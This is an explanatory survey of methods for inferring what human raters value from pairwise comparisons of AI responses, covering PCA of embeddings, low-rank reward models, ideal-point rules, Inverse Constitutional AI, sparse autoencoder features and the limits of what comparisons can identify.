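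A bigger limitation is that these models can only find weights for features on the analyst's list. No one can estimate how much the editor cares about "getting to the point" until someone has worked out how to measure it. One partial remedy is to keep the list and let the model add hidden dimensions to it. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) does this with purchases from an online wine retailer. Its score for a type of wine has one part for region, grape and price, one for general popularity, and one for hidden factors, which capture similarities in people's purchases that the labels do not explain. Such a factor might reflect the prestige of certain regions.

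The researchers who used the wine data assumed that a customer who had bought one type of wine and not another preferred the first, but the customer might never have noticed the other. They compensated by giving extra weight to comparisons between types that customers seldom come across. Their model predicted purchases better than a ranking by popularity did, especially purchases of wines that were new to the customer. Raters of AI text see both responses, so their choices need less correction.

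### When the analyst does not know what to measure

An analyst can work without a list of criteria by starting from embeddings, which already contain a lot of unlabelled information about each response. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang et al., 2025) applies this approach to 550,000 comparisons, some judged by people and some by a GPT model.

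They first ran every prompt and response through a network to get an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers for the smaller of their two reward models and 4,096 for the larger. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. The result, z, is a list of the same length that describes how the two responses differ.

The next step was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to simplify data with many columns. If each z is a point in a space with 2,048 axes, the 550,000 points form a cloud. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, then the longest direction at right angles to that one, and so on until it has as many directions as there are axes. In symbols, the analyst computes a matrix Σ, the average of zzᵀ over all the pairs, and finds the directions w that satisfy

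Σw = λw

where λ measures how far the cloud spreads along w. Each such direction is a component, and it can act as a simple reward model, with the entries of w as the factors in its weighted sum.

Finally, Luo and colleagues combined components to match a particular taste. They took a few example choices, checked how well each component predicted them, and gave the better predictors more weight.

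PCA finds the directions in which pairs vary most, which may not be the ones that matter to raters. Suppose each summary had only two numbers, for formality and hedging, and the editor didn't care about formality. The summary she chose would sometimes be far more formal than the one she rejected and sometimes far less, so the pairs would vary widely in formality. Her chosen summaries would be less hedged, but perhaps only by a claim or two each time, in which case PCA would rank formality first.

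The components hardly depend on the choices. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a pair turns z into −z, but (−z)(−z)ᵀ equals zzᵀ, so Σ stays the same. The method as Luo and colleagues describe it also requires the average of z to be zero, which an analyst can ensure by subtracting the average from every pair's z. The choices do affect that average, but subtracting it removes the plainest sign of what raters prefer. The raters' preferences properly enter the method only at the last step, when the example choices set the weights.

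The sign of a component is also arbitrary, as Luo and colleagues note, because if w solves the equation, so does −w. A component that runs from blunt to hedged could equally run from hedged to blunt, so the analyst has to look at the editor's choices to see which end the editor prefers.

Luo and colleagues argue that the components are still related to what ordinary reward-model training would find. Their derivation replaces a curve in the training equation with a straight line. They leave the line's slope, c, unspecified, but it works out to −1/4. With a negative slope, the derivation requires a direction along which the cloud has negative spread, which cannot exist. They call the connection approximate, but it seems weaker than that, so the case for the method depends on its results.

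The results are good, though PCA accounts for only part of them. The researchers tested the first 100 components on pairs labelled for particular qualities. With the smaller reward model, the best component for humour picked the right response 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. For user-friendliness, the figures were 80% and 51%. These figures overstate the method's advantage, because the researchers picked the best of 100 components after seeing the scores. But each quality had more than 80 examples, and the best of 100 random guessers on 80 pairs would get only about 64% right, so luck can't explain the humour result.

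A fairer test used five example choices per quality to set the weights on all 100 components. On the smaller reward model, average accuracy across five qualities rose from 71% for the ordinary version to 90% for the weighted components, but 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 85%. On the larger model, accuracy was 84% for the ordinary version, 88% for the better of two sets of random directions, and 93% for the components. Much of the gain on the smaller model therefore came from weighting many directions using a few examples. Using components instead of random directions added five or six points.

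It is also unclear what the components measure. Luo and colleagues did not inspect them by hand, because there were thousands. The component that did best on humour also tied for best on user-friendliness, so "humour" would be a poor name for it. It might track a lively tone or something else that funny and friendly answers share. Finding out takes other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for patterns they can name inside a network.

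### Shared dimensions and personal weights

PCA pools all the pairs and ignores who judged them. A low-rank model uses that information. It assumes that raters' choices depend on the same few dimensions and that raters differ only in how they weight them. In the notation of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, the score that rater u gives to response y to prompt x is:

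r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀVw_u

Here e(x,y) is the embedding, with perhaps 4,096 numbers. V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, where K is small and might be 8. Each column is a direction in the embedding space, so multiplying the embedding by V gives the response's positions on eight latent dimensions. w_u holds the rater's weight for each dimension. The score is the sum of the positions, each multiplied by its weight.

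With two dimensions, a response might have the position (1, 1), meaning one unit of brevity and one of hedging. The editor's weights are (1, −2), so her score for it is 1 − 2 = −1. Her colleague who worries about legal risk might have the weights (0, 1), so his score for the same response would be +1. They share the same V but would still disagree about which of many summaries to publish.

Sharing V matters because no rater makes enough choices to determine a reward direction alone. For the median rater in the Community Alignment dataset, fitting a separate direction would mean estimating 4,096 numbers from 67 choices. Fitting one for each of the 3,603 raters would mean estimating almost 15 million numbers. A low-rank model with eight dimensions has only about 62,000 (32,768 in V and 28,824 in the raters' weights), and the dataset has 233,319 comparisons to estimate them from. Once the analyst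 has V, each new rater adds only eight weights to estimate.

*Preference Completion* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) calculates how much pooling people's choices reduces the number of comparisons needed for a fixed list of items, such as films. With d₁ people, d₂ items and r dimensions, pooling requires about r(1 + d₂/d₁)log²(d₁ + d₂) comparisons per person, while treating each person separately requires about r·d₂·log(d₂). For 1,000 people, 1,000 items and five dimensions, the formulas give about 580 and 35,000, a sixtyfold reduction. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratio means more than either number. Pooling helps because when many people compare the same films, each comparison helps to place those films on the shared dimensions, which improves the estimates for everyone else.

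Almost every AI response is new, so the responses don't form a fixed list. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by applying V to embeddings, so the model can score a summary nobody has judged before. They learned V and the weights together from one group of raters. For a new rater, they kept V fixed and estimated only the weights, using a handful of that rater's choices.

In LoRe, a rater's weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. This makes them easy to read as shares of importance, but it prevents two raters from having opposite preferences on the same column. The editor's −2 for hedging is not allowed, so LoRe can represent that dislike only if V also has a column for bluntness. Eldagla and colleagues removed the restriction and compared the two versions on artificial raters with conflicting tastes. With one column, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, no better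 than chance, while the unrestricted version predicted 89%. With a second column, LoRe also reached 89%, presumably by using the two columns as opposite ends of one scale. An analyst who counts columns to learn how many things raters care about could therefore get different answers from two models that predict equally well.

Eldagla and colleagues also split each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal part, so that an analyst can check how much the personal part adds. On real data from PRISM and Community Alignment, they found no reliable benefit from it. While preparing the comparison, they found a bug in LoRe's published code that had inflated its reported accuracy. The code stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as a programming list, so every rejected response reached the network wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. All the columns of V had converged on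 a latent dimension that detected this punctuation, which no rater had seen, and the model predicted about 98% of new choices. With the formatting corrected, it predicted about 59%.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that low-rank models can find meaningful dimensions when the data contain them. The researchers had a language model play 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven pairs of opposites, such as preferring long or short answers. They then fitted a low-rank model to the choices without giving it the list of traits. Some of the dimensions it found were close to the assigned traits, including one from informal to formal and another from concise to elaborate.

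Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how many dimensions are useful. On PRISM's prompts, with 40 answers per user, using more than six dimensions brought little improvement. But their method needs several people to judge the same pair, because otherwise a disagreement could reflect differences between the texts rather than between the people. PRISM's participants held separate conversations, so the researchers used a language model to simulate about 50 users' judgements for each prompt. The result may therefore depend more on how a language model imitates people than on how people differ. Community Alignment would allow a better test because it has at least ten human judgements on each of its shared prompts.

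*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes each shared function in such models as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality, but the formula doesn't guarantee this because quite different sets of functions can produce identical predictions. The paper also points out that most of these methods give only a single best estimate of each rater's weights, so weights based on five choices look as definite as weights based on five hundred. It proposes estimating how uncertain the weights are as well.

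### When criteria do not simply add up

In the models so far, a rater multiplies each property by a fixed weight and adds the results. If this were accurate, the editor would always accept one more hedged claim in exchange for a summary twenty words shorter. Cutting ten words would also be worth the same to her however short the summary already was, so she would rate an empty summary best on length.

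An ideal-point model avoids this absurdity. The psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed that people have a preferred position in the middle of a scale and judge options by their distance from it. Suppose the editor judges summaries only by length, thinks 20 words is about right, and gives a summary of L words a score of −(L − 20)²/100. She then picks a 20-word summary about 90% of the time, whether the alternative has 5 words or 35. In a model with a single weight on length, her preference for the longer summary in one pair and the shorter one in the other would cancel out, giving a weight of zero. The analyst would wrongly conclude that she doesn't care about length.

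Political scientists have long used ideal-point models to describe differences of opinion, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes, and *PAL* (2024) applied them to language models. In one version of PAL, each person's ideal point is a mixture of a few prototypes that everyone shares, and a network learns how to measure the distance from that point to a response. Shenfeld and colleagues tested PAL on their simulated users. After 20 answers from each user, responses tailored with PAL beat untailored ones 61% of the time, compared with 85% for responses tailored with their own method. But those users were set up to prefer one end of each scale, such as long answers or short ones, and an ideal-point model helps little when no one prefers the middle.

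Some people follow a lexicographic rule instead of trading criteria against each other. They decide by the most important criterion and consider the next only to break a tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by first letter and then by second. An editor who did this would always prefer the less hedged summary and consider length only when two summaries were equally hedged. If she made occasional mistakes, she might still pick the more hedged summary 12% of the time. But that figure would stay at 12% when the more hedged summary was also ten words shorter, whereas the additive model predicts 27%. With about a hundred choices of each kind, an analyst could usually tell the rule from the additive model. Without pairs that differ in length this way, the analyst might fit a very large weight to hedging and miss the rule.

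Most of the people Morris and colleagues studied did not weigh and add up all the attributes. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites interviews about who should get a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 people used thresholds or other rules that a weighted sum cannot express. The paper proves that for some such rules, even the best weighted sum predicts scores about as badly as guessing. The fitted weights can also put the criteria in the wrong order of importance if some combinations of criteria are much more common than others in the data.

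Their alternative assumes only that doing better on a criterion never lowers the overall score. This allows thresholds, diminishing returns and criteria that matter more in combination. Because a model this flexible can easily fit noise, they add a penalty for departing from a weighted sum and set its size using held-out data. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, the method had up to 69% less avoidable error (the part a better model could remove) than a weighted sum. Most of the total error was noise that no model could remove, so its predictions improved only modestly. The method should therefore help more with understanding how people judge than with predicting their next rating.

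Fradkin and colleagues treated accuracy similarly in their study of Arena votes. They assumed that a less accurate reply is never better, all else being equal, but let each step on the ten-point scale have a different effect. That assumption is safe for accuracy but would fail for length if an editor wants summaries of about 20 words, because going beyond that makes a summary worse. Kitch and Shah's method also needs a score for each criterion and an overall score, so it can't be applied directly to pairwise choices or find criteria that nobody has listed.

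*Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) models pairwise choices without assuming that people score items by a weighted sum. Each item has a position on a few hidden dimensions, and each person has their own unknown function that turns that position into a score. The function can curve, so it can represent an ideal point, but it must be smooth, which rules out the sudden jumps of a lexicographic rule. The paper shows that the resulting table of scores is approximately low-rank, so pooling people's choices still helps.

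An analyst can build a smooth curve by adding simpler ones. The editor's score for length, −(L − 20)²/100, equals 0.4L − 0.01L² − 4, and the −4 cancels when she compares two summaries. A model that adds weighted features can therefore reproduce her preference exactly with one column for length and another for length squared. An analyst who found those two columns might report two criteria, a liking for long summaries and a stronger dislike of very long ones, when the editor has only one, a preference for about 20 words.

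## Describing the inferred dimensions in words

A low-rank model fitted to the editor's choices might give her a weight of −2 on its third column. The column is a list of 4,096 numbers, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it tracks hedging, semicolons or a formatting bug. The editor can't say whether she agrees with it, and a developer can't decide whether a trained system should follow it. They can do so once someone describes the column in words, such as "softens claims with words such as 'may' and 'possibly'". Anyone can then check the description by applying it to other summaries.

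Pairwise choices do not come with descriptions of the dimensions behind them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an analyst who has verdicts on each criterion can work out the winner, but cannot recover those verdicts from the winner. To get descriptions, researchers mostly either have a language model guess at reasons for the choices and test the guesses against them, or find the dimensions first and name them afterwards.

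### Inverse Constitutional AI

In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process. They start with the judgements and look for a constitution of at most n principles that would let a language model reproduce as many of them as possible. Nobody can try every possible list, so they use five steps to find a good one:

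1. A language model reads one pair and the rater's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it. For the tram summaries, it might propose "select the shorter response", "select the response that does not hedge" and "select the response that gives the vote count".
2. A program turns all the proposed principles into embeddings and groups the similar ones.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
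4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favours the first response, the second or neither.
5. The program drops principles that don't help to reproduce the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by their number of correct answers minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few.

Suppose the editor has judged 100 pairs. If "select the shorter response" matches 60 of her choices, contradicts 25 and does not apply to 15, it scores 35. If the principle about vote counts applied to only three pairs, the program would drop it.

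The last two steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them, performance fell on every dataset, and the constitutions did no better than chance where they had reversed the usual preferences. A language model, like a person, can easily produce a plausible reason for a single choice, and the only way to tell whether that reason is right is to check it against the other choices.

Findeis and colleagues first tested the method on choices they had generated from known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. From 30 pairs, it often recovered something close to those rules. Real human choices are a harder test, because language models' default judgments already tend to match people's. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons that four people each judged, a model following the inferred principles did about as well as one asked only to pick the better response.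 The researchers therefore reversed every choice, so that the model's default judgments would usually be wrong. With principles inferred from 65 reversed pairs, GPT-4o matched 66% of new reversed choices, compared with 27% without them, so the principles must have carried information about the choices. With the same principles, the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance.

Findeis and colleagues also used the method to look for biases. The principle of selecting a response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of choices on Arena and 58% in PRISM. The language model marked this principle as relevant to 97% of the PRISM pairs, even though Kirk and colleagues had told PRISM's models to keep their replies to 50 words or fewer. The language model was probably picking the longer reply in each pair. "Longer" would then be a better description than "overly lengthy", which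 implies that the raters made a mistake.

Another weakness is that many proposed principles fit only the pair they came from. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, give the example "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq" (a hot sauce). They asked the model for more general principles and kept the most central principle in each group of principles instead of a random one. In a second version, they also grouped pairs whose responses differed in similar ways and had the model explain three pairs at once.

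The second version raised the share of choices reproduced from 71% to 76% on pairs where one response had a much higher quality rating than the other. On ordinary pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the share rose only from 60.65% to 60.75%, or half a pair in the 500 tested. A constitution of irrelevant principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, reproduced 56.6% of choices on the same pairs, so the inferred principles added only about four points to what the model could do without useful guidance.

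*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) also has a model explain a choice, but requires it to split the explanation into yes-or-no criteria that a judge can check in one response without seeing the other. This makes each criterion easier to test, but rules out comparative criteria such as "shorter than the other summary". A preference for brevity would need a fixed limit, such as "under 20 words".

### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

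Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, find the dimensions before naming them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that rewrites a list of numbers as a set of features, most of which are zero. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, give a standard form:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is the original list. The table W_enc turns x into feature values, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. The table W_dec uses the remaining values to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x, and b is a constant adjustment. Training changes the tables and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only a few features can contribute to each reconstruction, each one tends to capture a distinct pattern that recurs in the data.

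Movva and colleagues define x as the difference between the embeddings of two responses, a vector of 1,536 numbers. Their autoencoder has 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. They adapted it so that a feature is positive when response A has more of some property and negative when B has more. For the tram summaries, a hedging feature might be −3, a length feature −2, and most of the others zero. PCA would usually give the same pair a nonzero value on every component, which makes each component harder to interpret.

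To name a feature, the researchers show a language model five pairs with large values for it and ask what distinguishes the responses. A second model then decides which response fits the description better in each of 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if the correlation between these answers and the feature's values is statistically significant. Across seven datasets, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, compared with 4.9 of the first 32 PCA components. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports a similar gap, 18 against 4, in a study of the choices of language-model judges.

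A description can pass the test and still miss much of what a feature responds to. With 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, and the average across all features was only 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Movva and colleagues accept that the descriptions are incomplete and advise analysts to read pairs with a range of feature values before relying on a description.

In the last step, they estimate how each feature relates to the choices:

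P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Now z is the value of a single feature, and ℓ is the difference in word count. β and γ are the weights on the feature and on length, and α allows for a general tendency to pick A. Hedging adds words, so without the length term an analyst might mistake the editor's dislike of long summaries for a dislike of hedging. The analyst should still report γ, because brevity is one of the editor's criteria.

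### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the paired responses differ in the relevant way, and expressed if that difference predicts which response raters choose. The editor's dislike of hedging, for example, is measurable only if some pairs differ in how much they hedge. Finding and naming the features does not require raters' choices, so developers can check which preferences a dataset could measure before they pay raters.

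Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets can measure different things. In PRISM, responses differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. In Community Alignment, they differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Movva and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two teams generated responses. An analyst who overlooked this could mistake a difference between the responses for a difference between the raters.

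The researchers used AUC to measure how well the features predict expressed preferences. AUC is the probability that the model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a pair where the rater chose A than in a pair where the rater chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a black-box reward model, which gives scores without readable reasons. The features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on Arena, but only 30% on HH-RLHF.

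The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers from these results because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. The features therefore capture little about accuracy, which Fradkin and colleagues found to be the most important quality to Arena's users.

Features that predict choices better can be harder to describe in words. Wedgwood and colleagues trained a network to predict the choices of language-model judges and extracted 32 features from inside it. These features predicted the choices with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, compared with 0.61 to 0.67 for features found without using the choices, but at most six of the 32 had a description that passed the test.

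Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, also learn from the choices directly. Their reward model has several small scoring functions and a router that weights each function according to the prompt. Ordinary training made the functions behave much alike. When the researchers penalised similarity and rewarded the router for relying on few functions at a time, 85% of the prompts that relied most on a given function came from a single category, such as cooking, up from 61%. Accuracy fell from 73% to 70%. A label such as "cooking questions" describes where a function applies, but an analyst would still have to find out what the function rewards in an answer about cooking.

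Movva and colleagues also compared their features with the explanations that Community Alignment's raters had written, which the method never uses. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether any of the four most active features matched the rater's explanation. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features. This suggests that the features capture differences people notice. It is weaker evidence about what people want, because the check ignored direction. For example, an explanation that praised a list would match a feature described as "uses paragraphs, not lists".

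The expressed preferences varied greatly between datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Arena's users liked an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked more than any other feature in the comparison. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning on Arena by 31 percentage points. Developers who combine such datasets may be training a model on conflicting preferences.

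An accurate description of a feature can still suggest the wrong criterion. In Community Alignment, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. When the researchers read the pairs, they found that sustainability was often irrelevant to the request. One person had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or buying second-hand. The raters probably wanted an answer to the question, and may still have cared about the environment. A system trained on these choices might learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

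Movva and colleagues note that their features correlate with choices but may not cause them. A correlation can still matter for training, because a reward model can learn it whatever the raters' reasons were. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random guessing would score 25%), and its other abilities did not decline.

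The researchers also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten results from each method on each of five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of their 50 features were statistically significant predictors of choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles tended to be broader, such as answering directly and with specifics, and did not include the dislike of refusals on Arena. But some principles still helped to predict choices when the researchers combined them with the features, so an analyst could reasonably use both methods.

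### Putting experts' knowledge into words

Cho and colleagues' study of maths tutors tests whether descriptions like these are useful to people. Its data resemble pairwise comparisons, because each example contains a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 examples and asked it to extract the experts' thinking as a series of steps. They compared these steps with a framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

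They then randomly assigned people with no maths tutoring experience to different kinds of guidance. The 456 people in the final sample each replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average with the score of an expert's reply to the same mistake.

| Guidance given to novices | Average gap below experts |
|---|---|
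| None | 0.84 |
| Framework from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's advice, written without examples | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's advice from examples, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's advice from examples, with no limit | −0.09 |

With the last kind of guidance, novices scored about as well as experts. Their advantage over novices who used the experts' framework came mostly from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The extracted advice told tutors to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort and to end with encouragement. The experts' framework included encouragement only as one option in a long list. The experts may have been able to explain the importance of encouragement, but the framework's format may have hidden it.

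In a further test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself. Replies based on generic tips for tutors of any subject, taken from two university and college websites, scored about as well overall as replies based on the extracted advice. But the extracted advice made replies more useful, by 0.4 and 0.6 points, which is better evidence that GPT-4o had learned something specific to maths tutoring. Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, did not manage this, and the advice it extracted led to worse replies than the experts' framework did.

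Eight experienced tutors checked the scoring on 40 replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well on usefulness (0.54). The study covered one subject and measured only immediate performance. It also tested whether the advice helped, not whether it correctly describes how experts decide. A researcher could test the advice's accuracy more directly by using it to predict which of two new replies an expert would prefer.

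### Whether a list of principles explains a choice

Suppose a method infers three principles from the editor's choices: prefer the shorter summary, the less hedged one, and the one with more exact figures. She then compares a short, hedged summary that has no figures with a longer, unhedged one that has exact figures. Two principles favour the longer summary and one favours the shorter. The list contains no rule for settling this conflict, but numerical weights would settle it.

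*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem by separating three roles. A discoverer proposes principles. An annotator decides whether each principle applies to a given pair and, if so, which response it favours. An executor combines those decisions into a single choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks a response, so nobody can see how it resolved conflicts between principles.

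The researchers compared this kind of executor with others whose rules are visible. Majority vote picks the response that more principles favour. Priority vote follows the applicable principle that has been most accurate. A decision tree is a series of questions about the annotator's decisions, each depending on the previous answer. They tested all of these on AlpacaEval, Arena and PRISM with six language models, using constitutions of 30 principles.

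The language model and majority vote picked the same response only 73% of the time when they used the same constitution. Chance agreement would be 50%, so much of the decision depended on how the constitution was applied.

Clifford and colleagues then refined the principles. They discarded weak candidates early, and showed the discoverer cases where a middling principle had succeeded or failed so that it could rewrite the principle. The rewritten principles often included exceptions, such as providing specific details "except when the prompt requests brevity". An exception like this puts part of the combining rule into the text. Agreement between the language model and majority vote rose to 78%, and every executor reproduced more of the raters' choices:

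| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The language model gained one point, which is less than the margin of error of about two points. Majority vote gained more and nearly matched the model, so an analyst with good principles may lose little by using majority vote, a rule anyone can check.

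Decision trees are a poor way to represent many small considerations. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number d of principles, which comes to 16,384 leaves for 29 principles. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to rely on a few principles and ignore the others.

The wording of a principle can also be ambiguous. When two language models both classified an original principle as applicable to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 72% of the time. A single model gave the same answer 81% of the time when it repeated the task. Much of the disagreement therefore came from inconsistency within each model, but some came from differences in how the models interpreted the wording. Refining the principles raised agreement between models only to 73%.

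When a constitution's principles are vague, a language model applying them may fall back on its own preferences, which can make the constitution look like a better explanation than it is. The irrelevant principles that Henneking and Beger tested are a useful control for this, because any success the model has with them must come from something other than the principles.

An analyst can make the combining rule explicit by treating each written criterion as a dimension. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) keeps a shared bank of criteria and has a language model compare the two responses on each one. It then combines the results into a single number, whose sign determines the choice. An analyst could also put the weights into words, and *From Weights to Words* (2026) presents a way for people to read and edit a model's inferences in ordinary language. The editor could then consider whether one hedged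 claim bothers her as much as twenty extra words, but she and the annotator would first have to agree on what counts as a hedge.

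## What comparisons cannot determine

Some questions about a rater's criteria cannot be answered with pairwise comparisons, however many the rater makes. Before an editor considers whether one hedged claim bothers her as much as twenty extra words, the analyst should check that the editor's choices can settle the question.

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one value for it. If the only problem is too little data, more choices narrow the range. The range for the editor's weight on brevity was 0.6 to 1.4 with 100 choices, and would be about 0.96 to 1.04 with 10,000. If a quantity is not identifiable, the range eventually stops shrinking, even with more choices of the same kind.

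According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), unlimited comparisons would give an analyst the probability that raters prefer one response to another, for each prompt and each pair of responses they compare. This is true whether or not the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If two explanations of the editor's choices give the same probability for every such pair, no number of comparisons can separate them. An analyst can therefore look for what comparisons cannot determine by changing part of an explanation and checking whether any of the probabilities change.

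### Whether both responses are bad

Adding the same number c to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing, because it cancels:

σ([r(A) + c] − [r(B) + c]) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Scores of 3 and 1 predict that the editor will pick A 88% of the time, and so do scores of −7 and −9. If both summaries of the council meeting give the wrong vote count, she will probably still pick the shorter, blunter one, and the record will look just like a choice between two excellent summaries.

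Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so every prompt has its own unknown constant c. If a reward model scores a summary of a council meeting at 5 and a summary of a football match at 2, we can't conclude from the choices that the first is better. The same problem arises within a prompt if raters compare short summaries only with short ones and long summaries only with long ones. Pukdee and colleagues find that the number of choices an analyst needs also depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses.

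Analysts often set the zero point by convention. Fan and colleagues fix each person's average score at zero, which doesn't change any ranking. But the convention adds no information. An editor who would publish every summary and one who would reject them all both get an average of zero.

The missing zero point does no harm in ordinary training. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

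π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives response y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies both the numerator and Z by e^(c/β), so the trained model stays the same.

The zero point does matter if the system must decide whether to publish a summary or leave the story to a person. An analyst can find it by asking directly about a single summary, for example "Would you publish this?" In principle, one such answer per prompt is enough, because the comparisons connect that summary to the others.

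### Strong preferences and steady judgement

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a gap of one point always produces a 73% preference. In practice, some people judge more erratically than others, and some responses divide opinion more. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore use a version of Thurstone's model. Each response has an average score r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much judgements of it vary:

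P(A preferred to B) = Φ([r(A) − r(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²])

The function Φ, which comes from the normal curve, turns any number into a probability, much as σ does. Doubling every r and every s leaves the fraction unchanged, so an editor with weights of (2, −4) can make the same choices as one with weights of (1, −2) whose judgement is twice as steady.

Suppose an editor's fitted weights count one hedged claim against a text as much as twenty extra words. Multiplying all her weights by the same number does not change this trade-off, but it does affect comparisons between people. If her weights are twice as large as her colleague's, she may care more about the criteria than he does, or she may only be more consistent in her choices.

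Fang and colleagues prove that two fixed quality thresholds fill this gap and supply the zero point as well. Raters judge whether each response clears a lower threshold τ₁, such as "publishable", and a higher one τ₂, such as "good". Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers that Φ turns into the two shares of yes answers. Then:

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "publishable" and 1 for "good". If a summary is rated publishable in 84% of judgements and good in 50%, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so s and r are both 1. If another summary is rated publishable in 69% and good in 50%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is 0, so s is 2 and r is again 1. The two summaries are equally good on average, but opinions of the second vary twice as much. This works only if judgements follow a normal curve and everyone means the same thing by "good". If the editor has a stricter standard than her colleague,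 the analyst still can't compare them.

The researchers tested the method on four datasets in which raters had disagreed. They derived the threshold labels from the scores of an existing reward model or of language-model judges, rather than by asking raters. With one dataset, accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose from 73% without thresholds to between 78% and 82% with them, but on a second test, two of the three versions with thresholds did about as well as the model without them. The scores used to derive the labels also contain information about which responses are good, so fixing the scale may explain only part of the gain.

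*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that error-free comparisons reveal the order of the options but not the distances between their scores. If the editor always picked the higher-scoring of two summaries, scores of 1, 2 and 3 would fit her choices as well as scores of 1, 2 and 300. Occasional mistakes would give information about those distances. If she picks the better summary 73% of the time in one pair and 88% in another, the second gap in scores is twice as large as the first, assuming that her mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry pattern and that the percentages come from many judgements of each pair.

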